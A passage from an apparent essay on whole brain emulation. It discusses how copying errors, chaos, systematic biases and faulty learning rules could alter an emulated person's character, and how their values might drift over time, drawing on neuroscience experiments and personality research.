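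Sandberg and Bostrom use the same idea to answer people who doubt that a digital computer can copy an analogue brain. Storing a quantity with M bits gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 × log₁₀(2ᴹ) decibels, and each extra bit halves the rounding error. If a neuron's voltage ranges over 100 millivolts, eight bits divide that range into 256 steps of 0.39 millivolts, so the rounding error is at most about 0.2 millivolts. The lowest estimates of the noise in a rat's cortical neurons are about ten times that error.

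Ignoring errors smaller than the brain's own noise is more reasonable for rounding errors than for a wrong parameter. Rounding errors vary from moment to moment, as noise does, but a wrong parameter stays wrong. Suppose noise moves a neuron's voltage up or down by about 3 millivolts, and a wrong parameter holds it 0.5 millivolts too high. At any one moment, the noise hides the error. Averaged over 100 independent moments, the noise shrinks to about 0.3 millivolts, while the error is still 0.5. A trait is something like an average over thousands of moments, so an error well below the noise could still change a trait.

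### One extra spike

*Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (London, Roth and colleagues, 2010) tested whether tiny differences in a brain's activity grow, as they do in a chaotic system. Recordings from the part of a rat's cortex that processes touch from the whiskers showed that one extra spike in one neuron produced about 28 additional spikes in the neurons it connects to.

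If each of those spikes produced 28 more, there would be 784 at the next step and about 22,000 at the one after. Activity can't keep growing like this in a healthy brain. Some of the added spikes presumably come from inhibitory neurons, whose firing prevents other spikes. But even if the total number of spikes stays steady, the extra spike soon changes which neurons fire and when.

London and colleagues calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts independently of outside stimuli. With that much noise, a code that depended on the exact timing of ordinary spikes would be unlikely to work. Large, fast jumps in voltage could overcome the noise, but they were very rare in the recordings. London and colleagues therefore think the cortex mainly uses a rate code, in which neurons carry information in how often they fire. If so, an emulation could get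 most individual spikes wrong and lose little, as long as its firing rates were right.

Experiments in awake mice gave similar results, with some complications. In the preprint *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex*, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2025) used light to trigger a few spikes in one neuron of the visual cortex while they monitored 100 to 300 of its neighbours. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the neighbours fired more and fewer than 1% fired less. Doubling the number of added spikes raised the response by only about a fifth, and the effect faded soon after the light went off. They also cite an earlier estimate that a spike in such a neuron influences fewer than 1% of nearby neurons, so it is still unclear how far a single spike's effects usually spread.

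Some parts of the brain are also less noisy than others. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) found in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* that responses to touch in layer 4 of the mouse's whisker cortex varied less than random firing would, and often as little as is mathematically possible. Noise would mask fewer errors in a region like this, and the timing of its spikes may matter. A single error tolerance for the whole brain would therefore be too strict in some places or too lax in others.

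### Why diverging activity need not change character

If a woman sees a bus one second later than she otherwise would have, her neurons will soon spike in a different pattern, but nobody thinks she has become someone else. People's characters survive this kind of chaotic divergence every day, so chaos alone does not destroy character.

A standard textbook equation called the logistic map shows the difference between a small error in the state of a system and a small error in its rules:

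x(t+1) = 4 × x(t) × (1 − x(t)).

In the logistic map, each step replaces a number x with 4x(1 − x). If the original starts at 0.3 and a copy starts at 0.3001, they stay close for several steps, but by the twelfth they have reached 0.55 and 0.15. In the long run, both spend the same share of their time at each level, including about 28% of it below 0.18. A second copy that starts at exactly 0.3 but uses 3.8 instead of 4, a 5% error in the rule, never falls below 0.18. If low values of x stood for calm, the first copy would be calm at different times from the original, and the second would never be calm.

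A brain is far more complex than this equation, and many systems tolerate a 5% change in their rules. The equation shows only that chaos scrambles the sequence of events without necessarily changing how often each kind of event happens. Dispositions seem closer to those frequencies than to a particular sequence. The spike experiments are consistent with this, but they lasted fractions of a second and didn't measure anything resembling a disposition.

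Chaos still matters when a decision is close. Sandberg and Bostrom note that stimulating individual neurons can sway a sensory decision, so two good copies of an undecided man might make different choices. If the choice was whether to emigrate, their lives would diverge a great deal, but a small change in the man's day, such as a different breakfast, might also have changed his choice.

### Adding up the errors

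Suppose a neuron has n inputs of equal strength, and each is off by about 20% in the copy, some too strong and some too weak, independently of the others. The typical error in their total grows in proportion to √n, while the total grows in proportion to n, so the typical error is 20%/√n of the total. With 10,000 inputs, that is about 0.2%. If instead every input is 20% too strong, the total is 20% too strong, however many inputs there are.

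Most real errors would fall somewhere between these cases. Let s be the typical error of one input and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two inputs. Then

typical error of the total = s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With s at 20%, n at 10,000 and ρ at zero, this gives 0.2% again. If ρ is only 0.01, it gives 2%, ten times as much. Errors that come from the same software and the same library of reference cells are unlikely to be perfectly independent, so a modeller shouldn't rely on the full benefit of averaging.

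Averaging also helps less if a few inputs dominate. If ten strong synapses supply half of the total input and the other 9,990 share the rest, independent errors of 20% in each synapse leave the total about 3.2% off.

Systematic errors are particularly harmful when they affect only one side of a balance. The next table gives the example of a neuron whose 10,000 excitatory inputs add up to 100 and whose 10,000 inhibitory inputs add up to 90.

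| Error in the copy | Excitation | Inhibition | Net input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Every synapse off by about 20%, independently | 100 ± 0.2 | 90 ± 0.18 | 10 ± 0.27 |
| Every synapse 20% too strong | 120 | 108 | 12 |
| Only excitatory synapses 20% too strong | 120 | 90 | 30 |

An error shared by every synapse does fairly little harm here, because excitation and inhibition rise together, but an error in only the excitatory synapses triples the net input. Neuromodulators and hormones act on particular classes of cell, so a wrong assumption about one of them would tend to cause a similarly confined error.

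Mistakes in tracing the wiring could be systematic too. If a scan missed 1% of connections and wrongly added as many elsewhere, most connection totals would stay about right. If it only missed connections, the whole brain would be a little under-connected. A scan would probably miss the thinnest nerve fibres first, which are 50 nanometres across or less, so the lost connections might belong disproportionately to certain kinds of neuron.

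The formula above is ordinary statistics and needs no experiment. Researchers still need to measure how errors are correlated in real reconstructions and how sharply behaviour depends on the totals. Dopamine agonists are probably the closest thing to a class-wide error in living people. They caused gambling problems in some patients, but most of the Luxembourg sample showed no sign of an impulse-control disorder.

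### Different settings, same rhythm

The best evidence that a nervous system can tolerate wrong parameters comes from the same small cluster of neurons that Byrnes used to argue for pessimism, found in the gut of crabs and lobsters. Part of the cluster generates the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in turn to move the stomach. Neuroscientists know how these neurons are wired and can easily see whether the rhythm is right.

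Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, built a computer model of the circuit with three neurons and seven synapses. Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to almost fix the receiving neuron's voltage. The model had five versions each of two neurons and six of the third. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations. To decide which ones worked, they measured 15 features of the real rhythm in 99 lobsters, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts.

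In 452,516 of the model circuits, or 2.2%, all 15 features fell within the range seen in real animals. These circuits were degenerate, producing similar rhythms from very different neurons and synapses. Every combination of neurons worked with some set of synapses, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength tested. In one pair of circuits with almost identical rhythms, every strength that Prinz and colleagues compared differed by at least a factor of three.

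Living animals seem to differ in much the same way. In *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, Marder (2018) writes that many important circuit parameters vary two- to sixfold between individuals. She suggests that each animal has found its own "good enough" solution.

Degeneracy means that many different combinations of settings work, but it doesn't imply that small copying errors are harmless. About 98% of the combinations tested failed, and a random step away from a working one may not land on another.

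Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, tested how random changes in conductances (how much current each set of channels can carry) affect a circuit's rhythm. They found 100 model circuits with similar rhythms but very different conductances, then changed the conductances at random by up to a chosen percentage. For each circuit and each percentage, they ran 1,000 altered versions and counted how many still produced the rhythm. Small changes usually did no harm, but with larger changes, more of the circuits stopped producing the rhythm.

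All 100 circuits were more sensitive to errors in the neurons' own ion channels than to errors in the synapses between them. This is a problem for the plan of scanning a connectome and filling in the rest from averages, because the channels would be filled in that way. The comparison isn't entirely fair, however, because the team altered 27 channel conductances at once but only seven synaptic ones. When they varied two conductances at a time in two of the circuits, the rhythm survived over 49% to 61% of the range for channels and 62% to 94% for synapses, so the circuits were again more sensitive to channel errors. But those tests covered only the main sodium and potassium channels, which have the largest conductances.

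Fournier and colleagues also caution that all the synapses in this circuit are inhibitory, and that a circuit dominated by excitation might depend more on its synapses. The circuit has only three neurons, so it cannot average out its errors as a cortical neuron with thousands of inputs might.

### Errors that don't matter and errors that do

In one simulated run, a neuron stopped spiking when its sodium conductance fell and its main potassium conductance rose. Another neuron's sodium conductance also fell, but it kept spiking because its potassium conductance fell further. Sodium pushes a neuron towards firing and potassium pulls it back, so the relative size of the two conductances matters more than either value alone. Errors that preserve this balance have little effect, even when they are as large as errors that upset it and can silence the cell.

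Modellers call parameter combinations "sloppy" if they hardly affect a model's behaviour and "stiff" if they affect it strongly. In 2007 Ryan Gutenkunst and colleagues examined 17 models from systems biology and found that each had a few stiff combinations and many sloppy ones. If brains are like this, an emulation could get most of its parameters wrong if it got the stiff combinations right. But which combinations are stiff depends on which behaviour the modeller measures, so one that has no effect on walking could strongly affect how long somebody stays angry.

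People also keep their personalities as they lose neurons. Bente Pakkenberg and Hans Jørgen Gundersen estimated in 1997 that people lose about 10% of the neurons in their cerebral cortex between the ages of 20 and 90. Parkinson's disease is a more striking case because the loss is heavy in one class of cells. By the time patients notice trouble with movement, they have usually lost between a third and well over half of the dopamine neurons in the affected part of the midbrain, depending on the estimate.

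However, these brains have decades to adjust. Surviving neurons can release more dopamine, and other cells can become more sensitive to it. An emulation would start with all its errors at once. It might correct some of them if it included the feedback rules that neurons use to regulate their own excitability, which Marder also models. But a rule that moved every neuron towards the excitability typical of its kind would also make a lifelong worrier's temperament more average.

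### Alike until the temperature rises

Two circuits with the same rhythm but different parameters may behave differently when conditions change. Crabs are convenient for testing this because they are cold-blooded and the temperature of the sea around them can vary by many degrees in a day.

In *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes*, Tang, Taylor and colleagues (2012) removed the circuit from crabs and warmed it in steps. Between 7 and 23°C, the rhythm became about four times faster, but the relative timing of the bursts barely changed and was similar across animals. Above 23°C, the timing varied more between animals. Many circuits became irregular and then stopped, each at its own critical temperature, while a few kept going at 31°C. Cooling restored the rhythm, although the team analysed only circuits that recovered.

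Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, isolated the three pacemaker neurons from each of 14 animals and heated them. The rhythm stopped in seven cases and kept speeding up to the highest temperature in three. In the other four, its speed levelled off or fell. In their mathematical models, oscillators that behaved very similarly at 11°C also diverged widely when heated.

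The reason is that heat speeds up different processes by different amounts. Biologists describe this with a number called Q₁₀, the factor by which a process speeds up for every 10°C:

R(T) = R₀ × Q₁₀^((T − T₀)/10).

Suppose two circuits each need a total current of 10 at 11°C. One gets 8 from current P and 2 from current Q, and the other gets 2 from P and 8 from Q. If P has a Q₁₀ of 1.5 and Q has a Q₁₀ of 3, the totals are 18 and 27 at 21°C, and 36 and 76.5 at 31°C. The numbers are invented, but they show how a difference with no effect in ordinary conditions can become large under stress. When Rinberg and colleagues gave every process in their model the same Q₁₀, the rhythm sped up without changing shape and never stopped. As with the synapses in the earlier table, a change that affects everything equally does much less harm.

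Neuromodulators alter how much stress a circuit can take. *Circuit robustness to temperature perturbation is altered by neuromodulators* (Haddad and Marder, 2018) reports that the crab circuit's rhythm became less stable when the nerve inputs that supply its modulators were removed. Adding the neuropeptide proctolin or the drug oxotremorine made the rhythm more resistant to heat, while adding serotonin made it less resistant. The point at which the rhythm failed also varied considerably between animals.

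Stresses can also add up. Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024), in *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, heated the circuit in acid, normal and alkaline fluid. The rhythms looked almost the same until shortly before they failed, but they failed at lower temperatures in the acid and alkaline fluids.

If human brains work like this, a copy could behave like the original person on every ordinary day and still react differently to a fever, a bereavement or a week without sleep. The stress it could withstand might have changed but still be normal for a human. This would be a real loss, even though nobody would notice it at first, because people partly judge one another's character by how they behave under pressure. The experiments only establish hidden fragility in a circuit that moves a crab's stomach. Warm-blooded animals keep their brains at a nearly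 constant temperature, so heat is a less natural stress for them than exhaustion or a change in hormones.

### Damage that changes conduct and spares intellect

Some brain damage can badly impair certain abilities and spare others, rather than causing a slight, general decline. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient, EVR, whose surgeons had removed a brain tumour and parts of both frontal lobes. He continued to score very well on intelligence tests, but he went bankrupt after a foolish business venture, couldn't keep a job and divorced twice.

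The behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia has a similar effect more gradually. Patients often become tactless, apathetic or indifferent to their families' feelings, but keep their memory and sense of direction fairly well in the early years. William Seeley and colleagues reported in 2006 that the disease damages large, spindle-shaped neurons early and severely in one frontal region, and that Alzheimer's disease does not. It isn't clear that losing these cells causes the change in conduct, since the disease damages much else, but damage concentrated in one kind of cell does at least accompany a change in character.

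These cases show that conduct can fail separately from intellect. An emulation with errors concentrated in a few frontal circuits might therefore speak fluently, remember its childhood and do its old job for a while, but treat people differently. The cases don't show how small an error could have this effect. EVR lost whole pieces of cortex, and patients with dementia lose large numbers of cells, whereas a copying error might only make the same cells a few percent too excitable.

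### Yudkowsky's serotonin example

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Faithful simulation* (2016) that very small errors could be dangerous if they were all in the same direction. He asked how one would instruct a powerful AI to scan a person and run a sane copy. He assumed that chaos rules out an exact copy, so the instruction would have to specify which differences are acceptable. His example of an unacceptable difference is a tiny systematic skew in the modelling of serotonin that turns the person into a psychopath.

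He hoped to avoid defining which changes in a person are bad. A simpler standard of faithfulness might rule out the serotonin skew, along with many changes that nobody would mind. He also wanted a standard that the AI could check without running whole brains, because a test that ran millions of trial brains for ten seconds each might create millions of people and then kill them. It would be much better to check neurons and synapses in small pieces of brain, perhaps as large as two interacting columns of cortex, and be confident that the whole brain would then be accurate too.

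Yudkowsky pointed out that checking simulated synapses one at a time can miss errors that affect the whole brain. The error in each synapse could be smaller than the random variation caused by heat. If these errors had no pattern, they wouldn't matter. But if every synapse released slightly too much serotonin, the brain as a whole could be significantly different.

If individual synapses vary by 20% and the model makes all of them 1% too strong, checking one synapse won't reveal the error. Averaging 10,000 synapses will, because the average has an uncertainty of only about 0.2%. A systematic error is harder for an emulation to tolerate than a random one, but it is easier to detect if someone averages over the right class of synapses.

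Deciding which totals to check means deciding which properties of the brain matter. Yudkowsky notes that one could describe the brain as calculating whether the number of synapse activations is odd or even, and nobody would care if a copy got that wrong. Serotonin is an obvious one to check, but an error might instead systematically affect some combination of receptors and cell types that no one had thought to examine.

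Yudkowsky gives no evidence that a small excess of serotonin would produce a psychopath, and there is some reason to doubt it, because antidepressants shifted traits such as neuroticism only modestly in trials. A copy with a slight serotonin error therefore seems more likely to be flatter, calmer or more anxious than the original. This is only mildly reassuring, because antidepressants act on brains that can adjust over several weeks, and an emulation may lack the mechanisms for doing so. The crab experiments also showed that extra serotonin can do little visible harm until some other stress occurs.

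Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that the natural standard is whether anyone can tell the copy from the original by its behaviour. Ideally, one system would build the copy and an equally capable one would try to detect differences, which the builder would then have to remove. He thought detection would probably be easy if the detector was powerful and the difference really important, but he expected Yudkowsky to consider it far too hard to rely on. Neither has tested his view on a simulated brain. Hidden fragility complicates Christiano's proposal, because the detector would have to see the copy under stress to learn how it fails.

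### A drugged brain or a broken one

In an online forum discussion about what a bad emulation would be like, one participant, who said he had taken only an introductory neuroscience course, expected very few borderline cases. He thought that slight errors in the model of each neuron would compound and make the copy seem inhuman within minutes. With a good enough model, he thought, negative feedback would suppress the errors, and nobody could tell the copy from the original.

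Another participant thought that a lossy copy might resemble a person whose brain chemistry was a little off. People already experience their neurons working differently when they are tired, drunk or upset. The first participant objected that alcohol and other drugs act through the brain's existing chemistry by changing transmitter levels, whereas a fault in an emulation could distort the rules by which neurons process information. The other replied that in an emulation built from neurons, a wrong rule would just make a neuron behave differently, as a drug does.

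The evidence fits neither extreme very well. Crab circuits are stable over a wide range but differ in ways that appear only under stress, so feedback can hide errors without removing them. Some patients on dopamine agonists want new things but still seem human to everyone who meets them, which makes them the kind of borderline case that the first participant thought unlikely.

A living brain could also have the wrong dopamine level or average receptor density, so medicine offers a rough guide to the effects of these errors in an emulation. Some wrong rules have no counterpart in a living brain. If an emulated synapse could strengthen but never weaken, or a protein that normally decays over days never decayed, the emulation would do something that no drug makes a human brain do. The copy might seem normal at first, because such an error grows as the emulation runs.

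Researchers could easily compare random and systematic errors of the same size in a computer model of the fly's brain. In the model by Shiu and colleagues, all synapses share a strength, W, so a 20% error in W would be systematic across the entire brain. Researchers could give each synapse an independent 20% error, then instead give the same 20% error to all synapses that use one transmitter, and compare how often the simulated fly still extends its proboscis. The result would apply only to a reflex, since the simulated fly has no disposition that the errors could change.

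## Change in values while an emulation runs

An emulation could closely match a person at first and gradually become someone else through drift, which is cumulative change in its traits or wants beyond what the original person would have undergone. Nobody has run an emulation long enough to observe drift, so the evidence comes from studies that tracked animals' synapses for weeks or months, surveys that followed people for years, and simple mathematical models.

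One way to prevent drift is to stop the emulation from learning. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that this would produce "a severely confused mind, trapped in anterograde amnesia", the inability to form new lasting memories. It might still hold a telephone number in mind for a few seconds, because ongoing neural activity may be enough for that. But an emulated man who found out on Monday that his business partner was cheating him would trust the partner again on Tuesday. His values would stay as they were on the day of the scan, but he would be very bad at pursuing them. He would also fail criterion 4, which includes the full human capacity to learn.

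### A wrong start and a wrong rule

An emulation therefore needs a learning rule, a formula for how each synapse changes with the activity around it. In 1949 Donald Hebb suggested that lasting change begins when two neurons fire together, and modellers have since written many rules. The simplest rules track only a synapse's current strength, while the most detailed track more than 30 signalling chemicals. In one common kind, the change depends on which of two neurons fires first, timed to a precision of under five milliseconds. Sandberg and Bostrom think it very likely that tracking strength alone is too simple, and that a handful of variables per synapse would account for most of what experimenters have observed, though gene-driven changes may need more.

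An error in the learning rule does more harm over time than an error of the same size in the starting state, because it recurs as the emulation runs. Suppose the scan makes a synapse 1% too strong. If the emulation then learns correctly, the synapse stays about 1% too strong. But if the synapse starts out right and the rule makes it 1% stronger each day than it should be, it is about 38 times too strong after a year. If the rule errs by 1% in the other direction, the synapse almost vanishes. Real synapses have limits, so the actual changes would be smaller.

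Experience can also correct some of the errors an emulation starts with. If the scan made a man slightly too fond of a colleague, a few months of working with her would probably correct it. Experience couldn't correct a faulty memory of his dead mother, because he would have no new contact with her. It also couldn't correct a wrong learning rule, because that rule determines what he learns from every experience.

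### How neurons hold steady

Hebbian learning is unstable on its own, even when implemented correctly. When two neurons fire together, the synapse between them strengthens, so they fire together more often and the synapse strengthens further. Living brains avoid this partly through homeostatic plasticity, slower changes that bring a neuron's activity back towards its usual level.

In 1998 Gina Turrigiano and colleagues blocked inhibition in rat cortical neurons in a dish. The neurons fired far more than usual, but over two days their excitatory synapses weakened and firing came back close to normal. When the researchers silenced the neurons instead, the synapses strengthened. A neuron's synapses all changed by roughly the same proportion, so strengths of 1, 2 and 4 might become 1.5, 3 and 6, which would preserve their relative strengths. In 2013 Keith Hengen and colleagues described a similar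 recovery in living rats. After they closed one of a rat's eyes, firing in the visual cortex dropped for about two days and then climbed back to its earlier level, although the eye was still shut.

A learning rule can include this kind of correction. In the BCM rule, which Elie Bienenstock, Leon Cooper and Paul Munro published in 1982, a synapse changes by

η × x × y × (y − θ),

where x is the sending neuron's activity, y is the receiving neuron's, η is a small learning rate and θ is a recent average of y². If y stays at 1.2, θ rises to 1.44. Because y is then below θ, active synapses weaken and y falls. If y stays at 0.8, θ falls to 0.64 and active synapses strengthen. Both changes push activity back towards 1. An emulation with a fixed θ would lack this correction, and might still behave perfectly well for the first few days.

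### Synapses that come and go

Synapses also appear and disappear. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Stability and dynamics of dendritic spines in macaque prefrontal cortex*, imaged the same dendritic spines week after week in four monkeys. In an average week, 6.0% of the spines disappeared and new ones equal to 6.6% of the total appeared, so the total hardly changed.

If every spine had the same 6% chance of disappearing each week, only about 35% of the original ones would be left after four months. In the one fully adult monkey that the team followed for that long, 87% were left. Much of the turnover was among new spines. About a third of them disappeared within the following week, but those that lasted three or four weeks usually stayed. Some sites gained and lost spines repeatedly, so a few of the 87% may have disappeared and been replaced. Even so, an emulation that had the right amount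 of turnover but removed spines at random would lose most of its original connections within months, along with much of what they stored.

The amount of spine turnover an emulation should reproduce varies with age and cell type. *Dendritic Spine Plasticity*, a review, reports that juvenile mice lose 13–20% of their cortical spines in two weeks and form only 5–8%, so an emulation of a growing brain would have to lose more connections than it forms. *A subpopulation of cortical VIP-expressing interneurons with highly dynamic spines* describes 16 dendrites on one class of inhibitory neuron, followed in mice for up to 54 days. Gains offset losses, keeping average spine density constant, which the researchers took as a sign of homeostatic control. *Chronic 2P-STED imaging reveals high turnover of dendritic spines in the hippocampus* covers only four days, but suggests that spines come and go faster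 in the hippocampus than in the cortex.

### Neurons that change what they respond to

A neuron's responses can change over weeks even when the animal's behaviour doesn't. Neuroscientists call this representational drift, which differs from drift in an emulation's traits. For the preprint *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) recorded neural activity in six mice as they ran round a figure-of-eight maze in 13 or 14 sessions over 47 days. They compared the pattern of activity at each point of the maze on different days. The correlation was 0.47 between neighbouring sessions and only 0.12 between the sessions furthest apart. The similarity fell to about 37% of its previous level every 33 days or so.

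Changes in the mice's movements explained little of this change. The team moved the reward from one side of the maze to the other for the last four sessions, so some of the change may reflect a new task. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (2026) attributes part of such drift to changes in how an observer samples a scene. *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time* also reports evidence of drift in people, over more than 30 scanning sessions, though *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* cites some studies that found none.

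The relation between firing patterns seems to survive. Suppose two neurons fire at rates of 3 and 0 in one corner of the maze and at 0 and 4 in another. Some weeks later they fire at 0 and 3 in the first corner and at 4 and 0 in the other. Each neuron now fires in the other corner, but the two patterns are exactly as far apart as before. Peters and colleagues found that the change in the mice was consistent with this kind of transformation.

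Any neuron that receives these signals must adjust as they change. If it had learned to treat activity in one neuron as marking the first corner, it would now respond incorrectly. Nobody has established how living brains keep their responses to changing signals stable, but an emulation would have to reproduce the mechanism whether or not its builders understood it. If a woman's visual areas slowly changed how they represented her husband's face, and the circuits that attach affection to it did not adjust, she might feel less and less on seeing him, even though no synapse had changed at an abnormal rate.

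### A small push every month

A simple equation shows how much can depend on these stabilising processes. Let x be how far a copy's trait has moved from the original's, in standard deviations. This unit measures how much people differ, and about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. Each month,

x(t+1) = (1 − k) × x(t) + b + noise.

Here b is a small constant push, perhaps from a slightly wrong learning rule, and k is the fraction of the deviation that stabilising processes remove each month. The noise stands for the month's events and averages zero. For a copy that starts at x = 0, the average deviation after t months is

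(b/k) × (1 − (1 − k)ᵗ),

or simply b × t if k is zero. With b at 0.01 and monthly noise of about 0.1, the equation gives these results.

| Pull back to normal, k | Average deviation after 1 year | After 10 years | Eventually | Typical random spread after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 0.12 | 1.20 | No limit | 1.10 |

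After a year, the three copies are almost indistinguishable. After ten years, the copy with k = 0.05 has settled at a shift of 0.2, which its friends might never notice. The copy with no pull-back has shifted by 1.2, enough to make a person of average anxiety more anxious than about 88% of people. These numbers are invented, but halving the push only halves the shift, while removing the pull-back makes the ten-year shift six times larger and leaves it without a limit. The outcome therefore depends mainly on whether the copy reproduces the stabilising processes. The random spread is not a fault in itself, because events would have changed the living person too.

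The pull also has to be toward the person's own baseline, because a pull toward the population average would make a lifelong worrier steadily less anxious. If he was one standard deviation more anxious than average, then with k at 0.05 and no other push, his copy would lose half of that difference in about 14 months and nearly all of it in five years.

### How much people change anyway

Psychologists measure personality change in two ways. Mean-level change is how much the average score on a trait changes as people age. Rank-order stability is the correlation between people's scores at two times, and it is high if the most anxious people at 30 are still the most anxious at 40.

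*Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combines eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries. Between the ages of 15 and 90, average extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations and neuroticism by 0.40, while conscientiousness rose by 0.48 and agreeableness by 0.22. The averages for the five main traits changed by about 0.017 to 0.026 a year. When 887 Americans rated how much various things change over a lifetime, they judged personality traits more stable than almost everything else on the list. Families may therefore mistake ordinary personality change in an emulation for a fault.

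A push of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 a year, about five to seven times those yearly changes. But individual changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average, and particular groups can change much faster. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* reports that medical students' agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations over six years, also 0.12 a year. A copy that drifted at that rate could therefore be mistaken for a person who was maturing.

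Rank-order stability helps to check the size of k. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis by Wiebke Bleidorn and colleagues, pooled 189 samples with 178,503 people. Stability rose through early life into young adulthood but increased little after 25. *Personality over time* (2021), a Replication Index blog post that reanalyses some small early studies, gives a rough estimate of 0.96 for the correlation over one year, which implies 0.65 over ten.

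If people's traits followed the equation above, with no constant push, the correlation over t months would be (1 − k)ᵗ. A correlation of 0.96 over a year implies a k of about 0.0034, roughly a fifteenth of the reassuring 0.05. With a pull this weak, a push of 0.01 a month would move a copy by almost a full standard deviation in ten years. People may instead return quickly to a personal set point that itself moves slowly, in which case a faulty emulation would be safe from pushes that didn't change the set point. Retest correlations aren't very good evidence for either possibility over the other, because they don't measure how fast a person recovers from a disturbance.

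Very long studies suggest that set points move. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* compares teachers' ratings of children with ratings of the same people 63 years later. Stability estimates for the six characteristics ranged from −0.16 to 0.26. The yearly figure of 0.96 would predict about 0.08 over that period. The estimates are imprecise, and different people did the rating at each age, but they don't support the idea that adults keep the character they had at 14.

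Only a handful of studies have followed adults' values over time, according to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*. Psychologists usually measure values by asking how much people care about things like security, tradition, novelty and achievement. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, followed 1,209 German peace activists and a representative sample of Germans, and found that values keep developing in adulthood but more slowly than earlier in life. Older people tend to care more about security and tradition and less about novelty, according to *Human Values Across the Lifespan*. This compares people of different ages, so part of the difference may come from when they were born.

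A copy of a 25-year-old that still had exactly the same traits and values at a subjective age of 60 would also be unfaithful. Most people become calmer as they age, and an emulation whose traits were pulled back too strongly toward their starting values would not show this change.

### Inaccuracy, experience and editing

An emulation's values could change because its biology is wrong, because of what happens to it, or because somebody alters it.

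| Source of change | Example | Would copies of one scan share it? | Would the living person have changed too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological inaccuracy | A learning rule that weakens synapses too little | Largely | No |
| New experience | Ten years of work with no living friends | Only if they live alike | Probably, in the same circumstances |
| Deliberate editing | An employer reduces the wish for company | Only if the editor alters them all | No |

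A change in an emulation's values counts against the accuracy of the copy only if biological inaccuracy caused it. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* cites three sources of value change in adults: upheavals such as war or economic crisis, physical decline with age, and life events such as marriage or retirement. An emulation might never decline physically unless its simulated body aged. It would still have life events, some of them new and possibly stranger than anything a person experiences.

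Running speed could change an emulation's values. If an emulation ran a hundred times faster than a living brain, a friend who took ten seconds to answer would seem to take about 17 minutes, so the emulation would probably come to prefer the company of other emulations. It would also live through a century in a calendar year, longer than any study of personality has lasted. If a person's standing on a trait has a correlation of 0.96 from one year to the next, its correlation over a hundred years would be about 0.02, so even an entirely accurate emulation could change that much.

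Isolation could have effects sooner. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 1966 study which suggests that people deprived of sensation or movement show intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days. An emulation running at a hundred times normal speed would go through three days in about 43 minutes. If the simulated house crashed while the operators were at lunch, the emulation might have similar deficits by the time they returned.

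Restarting a saved copy is also a form of deliberate editing. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon pointed out that somebody could save an emulation at a moment of peak productivity and reload it whenever it began to feel differently. A government could use the same method to keep people's goals from changing. In the drift model, restarting every month would keep the average deviation at or below 0.01. Each restart would also erase everything the emulation had learned since the save, causing the same amnesia as switching learning off, but once a month.

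Salamon also thought that emulations might improve themselves by altering their own brains, but warned that the brains could become "inhuman fast" once editing started. Biology gives some support for this warning, because the same receptors and enzymes serve many circuits. An edit that reduced a man's boredom might also reduce his curiosity. Some edits would be welcome, and a woman with PMDD, for example, might want steady hormones. An edit a person chose in line with her own values seems better described as treatment than as drift, though its later effects might surprise her.

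Competition could change the values of a population of emulations without changing those of any single copy. Salamon referred to an essay by Nick Bostrom about a world in which job skills become separated from the other things people care about. Suppose 1% of a firm's emulations would rather work than see their friends, and the firm expands that group by 20% a month while it keeps the number of others constant. After two years the group makes up about 45% of the workforce, with no editing, persuasion or faulty learning rule involved.

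### Two copies of one person

Two copies of the same scan begin with the same memories and values but then have different experiences. The drift model gives a rough estimate of how far their traits would diverge. With the noise in the table, the typical gap between two copies after ten years is about 0.45 standard deviations if k is 0.05, and about 1.5 if k is zero. The push b affects both copies equally, so it cancels out of the gap. Two copies that agree closely with each other may therefore both have drifted far from the original person.

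Human data can also be used to estimate how far two copies would diverge. If a person's traits correlate at 0.65 with the same traits ten years earlier, and two copies change independently, the copies would correlate with each other at 0.65², or a little over 0.4. Identical twins usually correlate at about 0.4 to 0.5 on personality questionnaires, so after a decade two copies might be about as alike in temperament as twins. This probably overstates the divergence, since shared genes and a shared past would lead both copies to change in similar ways. *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change* (2026) suggests why they would diverge at all, describing evidence that people's personalities change in different ways and that not everyone goes through the same transitions at the same time.

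Values would probably diverge more slowly than moods or habits, because adults' values seem to change slowly and the copies would live through the same wars and recessions. Life events would be the main cause of divergence. If one copy spent ten years caring for a sick relative and the other spent them running a company, they would probably no longer rank kindness and achievement in the same order.

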